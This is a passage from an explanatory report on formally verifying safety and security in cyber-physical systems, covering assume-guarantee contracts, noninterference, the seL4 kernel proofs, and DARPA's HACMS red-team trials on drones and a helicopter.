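In another case, with five robots on a grid, Pacti combined the robots' contracts at every time step and listed moves that would avoid collisions. The robots followed the resulting paths on the Robotarium, a testbed for small robots.

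### Contracts that describe behaviour over time

Linear inequalities can't express a requirement such as "the vehicle never stops for good". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to contracts in GR(1), the temporal logic fragment from the previous section. Contracts can now include conditions that hold at the start, always hold, or keep recurring.

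They tried this on an emergency-braking system with three components. A supervisor chooses a speed from the distance to an obstacle, the vehicle matches that speed to within 0.5 m/s, and the third component predicts how much room will remain a second later. The supervisor's contract assumes that it receives an urgent signal when the obstacle is within 10 metres, a warning between 10 and 15 metres, and neither beyond that.

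The vehicle's contract assumes commands of at least 2 m/s in its ordinary moving mode, but the supervisor's contract allows commands as low as a tenth of the distance. At 16 metres, the supervisor could command 1.6 m/s. The composed contract therefore assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning, which neither component's contract stated. Since warnings stop at 15 metres, this excludes every distance between 15 and 20. On a real road, an approaching obstacle would normally pass through that range, so an engineer would need to change one of the components.

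Narter and colleagues also computed a quotient for the supervisor. With a time step of one second, the speed it commands in metres per second can be no more than the distance to the obstacle in metres minus 1.5. The 1.5 metres include 1 metre of clearance from the obstacle and 0.5 metres for the vehicle's inaccuracy. The supervisor must also keep returning to commands of at least 2 m/s while the road is clear. The tool verified that the existing supervisor meets these requirements under the target's assumptions. Computing the composition and the quotient took 0.93 seconds in a typical run.

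Larger problems can take much longer. In one set of tests, removing two internal Boolean variables took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took over ten minutes. The tool could remove eight real-valued variables in under 0.8 seconds. In total, 16,000 random checks found no incorrect results. But on the harder cases, only about 35% of the assumptions the tool computed were exact, and the others were stricter than necessary. Over many compositions, this extra strictness could make a contract too restrictive to be useful.

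### Finding assumptions that every part can meet

AGREE and Pacti both start from existing component contracts. In a network where every part disturbs its neighbours, it can be hard to choose assumptions that all the parts can meet. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating such assumptions.

With two subsystems, the method finds the largest disturbance that the first can tolerate while meeting its own requirement. This becomes a limit on how much the second may disturb the first. The method then finds the largest disturbance that the second can tolerate while meeting both its own requirement and this limit, and that becomes a limit on how much the first may disturb the second. It repeats these steps until the limits stop changing. The limits can depend on each other because a disturbance at one time step affects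 the neighbour's state only at the next.

If the process stops, the resulting contracts are correct. For two subsystems, the assumptions are also as permissive as possible, provided that each assumption only limits the size of the disturbance. With more subsystems, someone has to decide how to divide each tolerance among the neighbours, and a poor choice can make the assumptions stricter than necessary.

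Monir and colleagues applied the method to a simulated electrical grid with two power sources and three loads. The voltage at each had to be within 45 volts of the standard 450 at the fifteenth time step. The computed limits ranged from about 25 volts for one load to 76 for another, and simulations from four random starting points met the requirement. The example covers only a short period, and using the method requires knowing how strongly each unit affects the others.

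### Interactions that no contract mentions

Composition accounts for an interaction only if the contracts include a variable for it. When two contracts mention different variables, the theory first extends each contract to cover all of them, and the added variables can take any value. If the sensor's contract doesn't mention temperature, it formally guarantees an accurate reading at every temperature.

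Suppose the cart's sensor sits beside the brake. Repeated braking heats the sensor, and its error grows from 0.5 metres to 1 metre. The cart may then hit the obstacle even though the calculation based on the contracts was correct. The sensor did not meet its contract at that temperature, but a supplier who tested it only in a cool room would not have discovered this.

Other interactions can have the same effect. The sensor's software may share a processor with the controller and delay a braking command. The brake's motor may draw so much current that the sensor briefly loses power. Another cart may push this one from behind, so it needs more room to stop. None of these would appear in the composed contract unless someone had included the timing, current or force.

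Once engineers know about an interaction, they can add a variable for it to the contract. Takayama and colleagues did this for timing by requiring the planner to wait for the controller to settle. But adding every physical quantity to every contract would make each component's proof depend on most of the machine, which contracts are supposed to avoid.

Testing doesn't fill the gap either. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether established methods of testing single properties can be soundly extended to contracts. Tests are the main evidence that many physical components meet their contracts. Before a complex machine is assembled, nobody can yet reliably identify all the interactions that its contracts need to mention.

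## How can a composed system stay safe under attack?

Many assumptions in contracts are reasonable because they rarely fail by accident, but an attacker can make them fail on purpose. Suppose each of the cart's two distance sensors gives a badly wrong reading once in a million readings. If their faults are independent, both are wrong together once in a trillion. But an attacker who can shine a laser into both can make them wrong whenever the cart nears the obstacle. Success rates are vulnerable in the same way. A vision system may recognise 96% of pedestrians, but an attacker who works out when it misses the other 4% can reproduce those conditions at will.

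A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, so engineers have to decide in advance what an attacker can observe and change. Seshia and colleagues call this the threat model. The contract for the cart's controller might normally assume that every radio command comes from the operator. If an attacker can transmit too, the contract has to allow any message at any time. But engineers can't drop every assumption, because no controller can stop a cart if an attacker controls its sensors, brakes and software. The threat model has to include the assumption that some components are out of the attacker's reach, and something in the machine has to enforce it.

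### Properties that compare several runs

A single run in which the cart hits the obstacle is enough to show that the cart is unsafe, but some security properties can only be checked by comparing runs. Suppose the cart's cargo is secret, and the cart broadcasts a status bit that anyone can read. In one run the cargo is cash and the bit is 1. To find out whether the bit reveals the cargo, an engineer has to compare that run with one in which the cargo is different and the public inputs are the same.

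Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it can depend on how a system's runs relate to each other. The most important example here is noninterference. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, write it for a program that starts and finishes:

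for all runs σ and σ′, if *L*₀(σ) = *L*₀(σ′), then *L*₁(σ) = *L*₁(σ′).

*L*₀ and *L*₁ are the public parts of memory at the start and end of a run. If two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same at the end, whatever the secrets are.

The formula also applies to the cart's brake. Let *L* be the memory that the brake depends on, and let an untrusted radio program take the place of the secret. Noninterference then means that nothing the radio program does can affect the brake.

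### How refinement can leak a secret

Code generation relies on refinement, which means that the program does only what its model permits. If the model is safe, so is the program. But refinement may not preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. Its output reveals nothing, because both values are possible whatever *h* is. A program that always outputs *h* refines this system, since the system permits that output, but it reveals the secret.

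The cart's model has the same weakness. It always permits braking, so a program that brakes slightly early whenever the cargo is cash still satisfies the safety proof. Anyone watching the track could then tell when the cart is carrying cash.

The original system would fail the two-run formula above because its output can vary even when nothing leaks. Specifications that leave choices open therefore need a weaker condition, called generalised noninterference. For any two runs, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. If one run has *h* = 0 and output 0, and another has *h* = 1 and output 1, there must also be a run with *h* = 0 and output 1. The original system has such a run, but the refinement removes it.

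A system that satisfies the two-run formula still satisfies it after refinement, because removing runs can't create a pair that violates it. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) makes the same point about observational determinism, a related condition that requires a system to look deterministic to outsiders. The drawback is that designers have to settle every open choice an outsider could notice.

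Leaks of this kind can occur in ordinary software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program whose threads share a stack. If each stack operation happens in a single instant, no thread schedule can force a secret value into a public variable. If a published concurrent stack replaces the original, some schedules can force the leak, even though the new stack is a correct refinement. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes how a malicious developer can exploit a specification that treats several representations of some data as the same value. The developer can hide information in the choice of representation and use it later to alter results.

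One response is to strengthen the definition of refinement. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires refinement to preserve "unwinding conditions", which are conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference. For example, a step by the radio program must not change anything the brake can observe. Engineers can check these conditions one step at a time, much as they check an invariant.

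### Contracts for hyperproperties

The contracts in the previous section were pairs of sets of behaviours, so they can't express noninterference. A hypercontract is instead a pair of sets of components, one containing the environments in which the contract applies and the other containing the acceptable implementations. Incer and colleagues define composition and quotients for these pairs too.

In their example, a circuit has a secret input *S* and a public input *P*, and its output for unprivileged users must depend only on *P*. Of the two existing parts, A outputs the correct value *f*(*P*) when *S* is 0, and B does so when *S* is not 0. For other values of *S*, each part may output anything, including the secret. The quotient gives the requirement for the missing part. One solution is a switch that passes on A's output when *S* is 0 and B's output when it isn't. The switch reads the secret,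 and A and B may each leak it, but the whole circuit always outputs *f*(*P*), so it doesn't reveal *S*.

The circuit has no memory and no physical dynamics. Incer and colleagues also give a finite way to write down hyperproperties that still hold when behaviours are removed, by listing the largest acceptable components. But if two requirements each need a list of ten components, their quotient may need up to ten billion.

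### Making the architecture diagram enforceable

Engineers draw a system's components as boxes joined by arrows, and when they calculate with contracts, they assume that components affect each other only along the arrows. An ordinary operating system can't guarantee this. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that mainstream systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. An attacker who takes over the cart's radio program could use such an exploit to reach the brake.

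A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that isolates components and allows only declared communication. The best-known verified example is seL4, which has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It controls access through capabilities, each of which gives a program particular rights to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel. Suppose the cart's radio program has a capability to send messages to a filter, the filter has one for the controller, and the controller has one for the brake. An attacker who takes over the radio program can send messages to the filter but can't reach the brake directly. VeriPhy depends on this kind of isolation to protect its checking program from the unproved controller.

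The seL4 project has proved several properties of the kernel. Functional correctness means that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it can't learn information without authorisation. For some processors, a proof of binary correctness extends these results from the C code to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

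The original confidentiality theorem, which NICTA (2013) presented for 8,830 lines of C, is an intransitive form of noninterference. It lets information flow from the radio to the controller through the filter without allowing a direct flow. All the security theorems depend on the configuration. If an engineer gives the radio program write access to the brake's memory, seL4 will correctly allow it to write there.

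The proofs cover different properties on different processors. The table draws on seL4's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and news from Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs. A dash means these sources list no completed proof.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
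| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting virtual machines | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | – | – | – |

All these proofs are for a single processor core. Work continues on a multicore design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Another version of the kernel limits how much processor time each program can use, so a busy radio program can't delay the cart's braking. In June 2026 Proofcraft completed the proof of that version's functional correctness on RISC-V.

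### What the seL4 proofs assume

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. People have found small defects in the unverified parts of the trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these parts, which include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself.

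Devices are a particular concern for cyber-physical systems. A network card with direct memory access can write to memory while bypassing the processor's protection, and the proofs assume that no such device misbehaves. Extra hardware can restrict these devices, but the verified configurations don't yet cover it.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. Processors keep recently used data in fast memory called a cache, so one program can affect how quickly the next one runs. A malicious program could use this to signal a secret to an accomplice. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a defence called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own share of the cache where it can. Where it can't, it clears the shared hardware and waits for a fixed time before switching programs. Many processors lack the necessary instructions, though an open RISC-V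 design now has them. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is still in progress.

Sison also describes a gap between the kernel and the verified programs that run on it. Proofs about those programs assume that system calls behave as the seL4 manual describes. The kernel's proof shows that its code matches a mathematical specification, but nobody had proved that the specification implies the manual's descriptions. In July 2026 the missing proofs were almost complete for a few cases.

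### BriefCASE

Isolation limits an attacker who controls one component, but harmful messages can still travel along the permitted connections. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) presents BriefCASE, a set of tools that changes an architecture to deal with such threats. The example is a surveillance drone whose mission computer originally had four software components: a radio, an old flight planner that runs on Linux, a program that divides flight plans into waypoints, and a link to the flight-control computer. Analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements.

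One requirement was that the planner receive only well-formed commands from the ground. BriefCASE meets it in several steps:

1. The engineer chooses a filter, and the tool inserts it between the radio and the planner.
2. The filter gets a contract that assumes nothing about incoming messages and guarantees that only well-formed ones pass.
3. AGREE, the contract checker from the previous section, checks that this guarantee satisfies the assumptions of the components that follow.
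4. Another tool, SPLAT, generates the filter's code and proves that it matches the contract down to the machine code.
5. A code generator configures seL4, and a solver proves that the configuration contains every connection in the model and no others.

BriefCASE also maintains an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. One claim is that no path bypasses the filter. If an engineer later connects the radio directly to the planner, the evidence no longer supports that claim.

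BriefCASE also put the drone's planner and its copy of Linux in a virtual machine, where the planner runs unmodified but isolated. One monitor raises an alert if a flight plan enters a forbidden area, and a second raises one if the planner stops responding. Before accepting commands, the drone requests evidence of what software the ground station is running, a process called remote attestation. Each request contains a new number so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer. A gate then passes messages only from ground stations whose evidence was acceptable.

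A filter can't stop a command that is well-formed but harmful, and a monitor catches only the kinds of harm that somebody specified. The proofs for the underlying kernel are also limited. seL4's current list shows only functional correctness for the drone's board in the mode that hosts virtual machines, although Cofer and colleagues describe the kernel as fully verified.

In a second trial, avionics engineers with no experience of formal methods used BriefCASE to connect tablet computers to the avionics of a CH-47F helicopter in a laboratory. The researchers helped them write contracts, and the engineers finished on time and within budget. They had to write the network adapters by hand, and the seL4 proofs did not yet cover the processor they used. At the seL4 summit in 2025, Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90%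 in a year.

### A lockout that blocks the brakes

A security measure can itself make a machine less safe. Suppose the cart's operator can stop it by radio, using a secret code, and two teams write contracts for the receiver:

- Safety: when the operator sends a stop command with the correct code, the cart starts braking within 0.1 seconds.
- Security: after three wrong codes in a row, the receiver ignores all commands for 60 seconds, so that nobody can guess the code.

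A receiver can easily meet either contract alone. Engineers can check whether it can meet both by combining them into one contract, an operation that Incer and colleagues call merging. The merged contract is consistent if at least one implementation satisfies it. Suppose an attacker sends three wrong codes, and ten seconds later the operator sends a stop command. The safety contract requires the cart to brake, but the security contract requires the receiver to ignore the command. The receiver can't control which messages arrive, so no implementation satisfies both contracts. Separate tests would probably miss this conflict, because the safety team has no reason to send wrong codes and the security team has no reason to stage an emergency.

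An engineer could make the contracts consistent by adding an assumption to the safety contract that nobody sends three wrong codes in a row. An attacker can violate that assumption in seconds, though it might be reasonable if wrong codes came only from typing mistakes. Once it is violated, the receiver would have no obligations under the stronger of the two forms of merging that Incer and colleagues define.

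A better solution is to accept stop commands even during a lockout and without a code. An attacker could then stop the cart at any time, which is a nuisance on a warehouse floor but dangerous on a railway crossing. A drone in flight may have no equivalent of stopping. The merged contract exposes the conflict, but people have to decide which risk to accept.

Other conflicts are about time. Seshia and colleagues note that standard methods of authenticating messages don't suit the networks inside cars, which have strict deadlines. If checking each braking command took 0.05 seconds, the cart in the previous section would have to brake at a reported distance of 12.5 metres instead of 12.

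### False sensor data

None of the measures above prevents an attacker from falsifying a sensor's measurements. A laser or electromagnetic interference can change a measurement before any software receives it. The sensor still runs its genuine program and sends well-formed messages along a permitted channel. Seshia and colleagues describe research on such attacks against car sensors and implanted medical devices.

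One defence is to use several sensors. Suppose the cart has three, each accurate to within 0.5 metres unless an attacker has interfered with it, and the controller uses the middle reading. If the attacker corrupts one sensor, the middle reading still equals one of the other two or lies between them, so it is also accurate to within 0.5 metres. If the attacker corrupts two, they can choose the result. Identical sensors are a poor choice because an attack that works on one may work on all of them. A more general technique, secure state estimation, searches for a position and speed that fit both the laws of motion and all but a few of the readings.

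Another defence is to look for physically implausible changes. The helicopter engineers built monitors for ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions, to detect inconsistent trends in position and velocity. Such checks work best against sudden changes. Suppose the cart's sensor reports every 0.1 seconds, and a monitor compares each reading with the one before. If each reading can normally be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the monitor must tolerate a discrepancy of up to 1 metre. An attacker who increases the error by 0.1 metres with each reading stays well within that limit. After two seconds, a reading of 12 metres can mean that the obstacle is only 10 metres away, which is too close for the cart to stop.

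### Attackers and physics in the same contract

A contract can state how much interference a component can tolerate. Suppose the three sensors send their readings over separate links. The sensor contract assumes that the attacker deceives at most one sensor, and the network contract assumes that the attacker alters at most one link. An attacker who deceives sensor A and alters the link from sensor B satisfies both assumptions, but two of the three readings reaching the controller are false. AGREE could find this mistake because it is visible in a single run.

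Combining noninterference with continuous motion is harder. In *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*, Bakirtzis (2021) calls unification the foremost problem in assuring cyber-physical systems, and gives the dependence between safety and security as an example. He proposes category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies relationships between structures, as a common language. But his framework still uses contracts for safety and tests for security.

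Security proofs for individual components are becoming much easier to obtain. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove secrecy and authentication for the Signal messaging protocol's code, down to the machine code. A similar proof for the cart's radio could show that only the operator can issue a command, but not that the command arrives before the cart has to brake, since an attacker could jam the radio.

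To prove that a complex machine stays safe under attack, engineers would need contracts that state which components an attacker may control, what the attacker can learn or change through them, and how far the machine can then move before it responds. Nobody can yet reliably write such contracts for every component and combine them into a proof for the whole machine.

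## What happened when whole aircraft were built this way?

In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether mathematical proof could protect real vehicles from hackers. In 2011 a research team had shown that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One of their four methods was a song on a CD that triggered a memory bug in the car's player. HACMS ran in three phases of 18 months each. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes it from the managers' side.

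The aircraft team worked with a hobbyist's quadcopter, whose design everyone in the programme could see, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. The team developed its techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

A separate group of professional hackers, called the red team, attacked the vehicles before the work started and again after each phase. They typically had six weeks and access to all the design documents and source code. At first they were allowed only remote attacks, because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once. The programme assumed throughout that the hardware was correct.

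The red team easily broke into the original aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded the aircraft to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that their helicopter was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

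### One command, from the radio to the motors

One of the team's requirements was that an aircraft execute only well-formed commands from its ground station. The team placed no limit on what an authorised user may order, since the military might have good reason to crash its own drone. The requirement therefore doesn't protect against someone who steals an operator's identity. It also can't ensure that a command arrives, because an attacker can always jam the radio.

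To meet the requirement, the team first needed to know every path that a command could take. They described the software components and their connections in AADL, the architecture language from the earlier sections. The Resolute tool then built an assurance case from this model. The claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station required arguments that the encryption is correct and that commands are always decrypted before they reach the components that execute them.

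Resolute can check the second by following the connections in the model. In effect, a component receives only decrypted messages if each of its inputs comes from the decryption component or from another component that receives only decrypted messages.

The helicopter needed a further check because it uses STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. Stations have different levels of authority. One might be allowed to point the camera but not to change the route, so a genuine, well-formed message can still come from a station that isn't authorized to send it. The team used the contract checker AGREE to verify that the helicopter doesn't act on a message from a station whose level is too low, and that it grants a level only if its current state and the permissions agreed before the mission allow it.

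AGREE's proofs assume that each component meets its contract. The component that reads incoming messages is especially exposed to attack. In an ordinary C program, a message longer than expected can overwrite neighbouring memory and let its sender run code on the aircraft.

The company Galois designed a programming language called Ivory to rule out errors like this. Ivory compiles to C, but its arrays have fixed lengths, its programs can't do arithmetic on memory addresses, and its pointers always point to something. A companion language, Tower, describes concurrent tasks and the connections between them. Its compiler generates both the C code that links the tasks and an AADL model of them. The quadcopter's running code and the model being analyzed could therefore come from the same description.

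Memory safety is only part of what a contract requires. An Ivory program that accepted every message, including the bad ones, could still be memory-safe.

All this would be useless if a hacked camera program could send commands straight to the flight controls. Each aircraft had one computer for communication and the mission, and another for flight. The mission computer ran seL4, the verified kernel, which allows only the communication its configuration permits.

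A tool called Trusted Build produced the configuration. It read the AADL model and generated the operating-system settings, the task priorities and the code that passes messages between tasks. The team verified the message-passing code for seL4 in the proof assistant Isabelle, but most of the tool had to be trusted without proof. If a bug in Trusted Build had added a connection that wasn't in the model, seL4 would have allowed it, and the proofs about the model would still have succeeded.

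The evidence that the aircraft executes only proper commands included an analysis of the architecture, a language that prevents memory errors, a proof about the kernel, and a largely unverified tool that connected them. Nobody combined these into a single theorem.

### Three rounds of attack

The original quadcopter ran one undivided block of software, so anyone who broke into part of it controlled everything. In the first phase, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the software's 100,000 lines. After 16 months, the quadcopter could stabilise itself and hold its height and direction, and about 80% of its navigation between GPS waypoints worked.

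Fisher and colleagues list three system-wide properties that the team had proved by then:

- The software is memory-safe.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- Every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller.

The third is a liveness property, and without it an aircraft that ignored all messages would pass. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the theorem would still hold if a command to climb took a minute to reach the motors.

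The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt this version by radio and failed.

In the second phase, the team dealt with a more common situation, in which engineers can't replace all of a vehicle's software. They deliberately added an unverified camera program running on Linux and confined it to its own partition on the mission computer, while the security-critical code ran in another partition. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way.

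This time the red team also received root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there with full administrator rights. In six weeks they found no way to break out of the partition or disturb either aircraft's flight. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight. Fisher and colleagues report that the attack destroyed the camera program, but all the functions needed for flight kept working.

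DARPA describes a similar test on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard. Again the attackers could not leave their partition, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

In the third phase, the attacks came through people and parts an operator would normally trust. In one, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket injected a virus, which tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious code hidden in the camera's software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into a simulated no-fly zone. Both attacks failed against the final software.

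The first round doesn't show clearly how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter sent and received commands unencrypted, so ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the baseline attacks. The root-access test is better evidence because the attackers started with access to the aircraft's software and knew all the surrounding code, so the result depended on whether the isolation worked. Still, a skilled team's failure over six weeks doesn't prove that no attack exists.

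### What the red team still found

At a press briefing in 2017, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft team, went further and said they had proofs that their systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). According to DARPA's own account, nobody has hacked the system, even at a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON.

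Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is more cautious. It credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says vulnerabilities remained at the end. The report covers ground vehicles as well as aircraft. Cofer and colleagues quote another red-team document, which found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components. The two findings are compatible because the remaining problems were mostly of other kinds.

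Some of the problems were in the specifications. During the third phase, the team gave both aircraft geofencing, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues say the helicopter's version was proved functionally correct. Draper nevertheless lists a geofence violation that happened on one of the programme's air platforms because the specification did not match what people wanted.

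A correct monitor could allow this. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s, with a turning acceleration of 4 m/s², has a turning radius of 20²/4 = 100 metres. If the specification requires the monitor to order a turn when the drone reaches the boundary, the drone will fly 100 metres outside even if the monitor is implemented perfectly.

The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. The cart's braking rule would fail in the same way if its value for *B* were wrong.

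Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had put out of scope early on. The red team discovered a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. A replayed message can be well-formed and correctly encrypted, so requiring only those two properties doesn't rule it out. Once the team knew about the attack, they showed that a model checker could also find it, using a model extracted from the generated C code.

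Draper's last category was misuse of the tools. Non-experts could not always tell what each tool had verified, so they might believe they had more protection than they did.

### Proofs about messages, not about flying

Boeing moved the helicopter's flight computer software to VxWorks, a commercial operating system that wasn't formally verified, and kept it there because of the particular hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. That argument is reasonable for remote attacks, but it doesn't cover accidental failures of VxWorks. The quadcopter's flight computer used eChronos, a small operating system with its own formal verification.

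Neither aircraft had a proof that it would fly safely. Boeing rewrote the outer loops of the helicopter's flight control in Ivory, and the team rewrote all of the quadcopter's. This ruled out many programming errors, but it didn't show that the calculations would keep the aircraft stable in a gust of wind. The evidence for that came from flight tests. The quadcopter estimated its own motion with Kalman filters, a standard way to combine noisy measurements, and Ivory's guarantees don't cover the accuracy of those estimates.

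This was a sensible choice for a programme about hacking, because aircraft makers already had long experience of testing flight controls, while the red team had found on its first visit that there was little protection against an attacker. But the proofs about the two aircraft do not cover how the vehicles move, as the proofs about the hybrid programs for the cart and ACAS X do.

### INSPECTA

Rockwell Collins later became part of Collins Aerospace. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, the same team then led a DARPA programme on designing security in from the start, which produced BriefCASE. Collins now leads the INSPECTA project within a newer programme, PROVERS. It aims to let product engineers build and maintain verified systems without specialist training in proof.

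INSPECTA keeps the structure of HACMS. It replaces Ivory and Trusted Build, and adds newer languages for models and contracts alongside AADL and AGREE. Hardin (2025) sets out which tool covers which layer:

| Layer | HACMS aircraft | INSPECTA |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture model | AADL | SysML v2 or AADL |
| Contracts | AGREE | AGREE and GUMBO |
| Component code | Ivory | Rust, checked by Verus |
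| From model to running system | Trusted Build | HAMR |
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 | seL4 |

*Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* (Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues, 2025) explains the process using infant incubator software, an example from a US aviation handbook on writing requirements. The software has nine real-time tasks and about 40 requirements for individual components. One task runs once a second and determines whether the heater should be on.

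The engineer first describes this task in SysML v2, a new standard language for modelling systems. The description lists the task's inputs, which are the current temperature, the two ends of the desired range and the operating mode, and its one output, the command to the heater. The engineer then writes the requirements as a contract in a language called GUMBO. In simplified form, one clause is:

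```
assume    mode == Normal and current_temp < lower_desired_temp;
guarantee heat_control == On;
```

Kansas State University leads the development of HAMR, a tool that generates nearly everything around the engineer's own code. It produces the seL4 configuration, the code for communication and scheduling, and an empty Rust function for the task. It also translates the contract into conditions that Verus, a verifier for Rust, can check. The engineer fills in the function, and the editor shows an error until Verus can prove that the code meets the contract. HAMR can also generate a test program that runs the task on random inputs and checks each output against the same contract.

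Every task reads its inputs, computes without interruption and then sends its outputs. No other task can change the inputs during a calculation, so Verus can treat the task as a mathematical function from its inputs and stored values to its outputs. The engineer therefore avoids the hard problem of reasoning about programs that interfere with each other.

Verus fills one of the gaps in HACMS. Ivory guaranteed only that a component's code was memory-safe, whereas Verus checks the code against the component's contract. The link between the model and the running system is still weak, however, because Verus's proof covers only the function the engineer writes. Generated C code delivers that function's inputs and collects its outputs, and the proof relies on the assumption that it does so correctly.

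Hatcliff and colleagues wrote more than 150 pages of definitions in Isabelle to define what "correctly" means. But they connect these definitions to the code generator only by manual inspection. HAMR's *General Concepts* lists formal proofs of that connection among its longer-term research goals.

### From the incubator to the drone

These tools are intended for Collins's "Launched Effects" line of small, expendable drones that launch from tubes. The drones' mission software already exists, and nobody plans to verify all of it. The plan, which resembles the second phase of HACMS, is to run the existing software in a virtual machine on seL4 and surround it with small verified components that filter its messages and monitor its behaviour.

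Cofer reported the first step in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (September 2025). Collins's RapidEdge software, which lets several drones plan and carry out a mission together, ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. It completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real type of processor but no real aircraft. The simulated drones behaved as the drones had in an earlier flight demonstration.

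RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's multicore support was not ready, so two of its applications ran on other computers in the simulation. At that stage, the drone had a verified kernel under its software, but the planned verified firewall, network guard and behaviour monitor had yet to be added.

Work on those components has gone furthest on a public test platform, a drone system that Collins's partner DornerWorks maintains. DornerWorks turned the rules of a network firewall into contracts and used Verus to check the Rust code against them. Hatcliff and colleagues report that this cut development time by a factor of ten, but the figure comes from one component.

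The 2026 results are mainly about better tools. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) used an AI assistant to produce more than 40 contracts for the incubator and code that passed verification, written in a subset of the Scala language. They listed verified Rust on seL4 and the DornerWorks system as the assistant's next tasks.

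Hatcliff (2026, September) described an extension of HAMR from single components to whole systems. The tool can now generate monitors that check contracts while the system runs, including contracts about how several components behave together. These monitors can detect a broken contract, but they don't prove in advance that a contract will hold.

Other talks at the seL4 Summit (2026) dealt with the layers underneath. Galois had verified an existing driver for a network card, the kind of program that both HACMS and VeriPhy had to trust. To do this, Galois had to reconstruct the card's behaviour from its data sheet and replace seL4's system calls with simple substitutes. Another speaker warned that data sheets are often wrong or incomplete. Researchers at the University of New South Wales were also re-establishing limits on how long the 64-bit kernel can take to respond, which any proof about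 braking or turning in time would need. Sison describes a gap in these same layers, between the kernel's specification and the assumptions of the programs that run on it.

No complete vehicle yet has a single proof that runs from the physics of its motion to its machine code. A proof that one of these drones never leaves its permitted area would have to start with how the drone turns in the wind and how wrong its position estimate can be. It would also have to cover the geofencing code, the time the processor needs to run it, the drivers that carry its commands to the motors, and the kernel that protects it from the rest of the software. VeriPhy linked a model of motion to machine code, but only for a small, slow robot. The HACMS team protected whole aircraft from attack but left their motion out of the proofs.

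## How can a verified system contain parts that nobody can verify?

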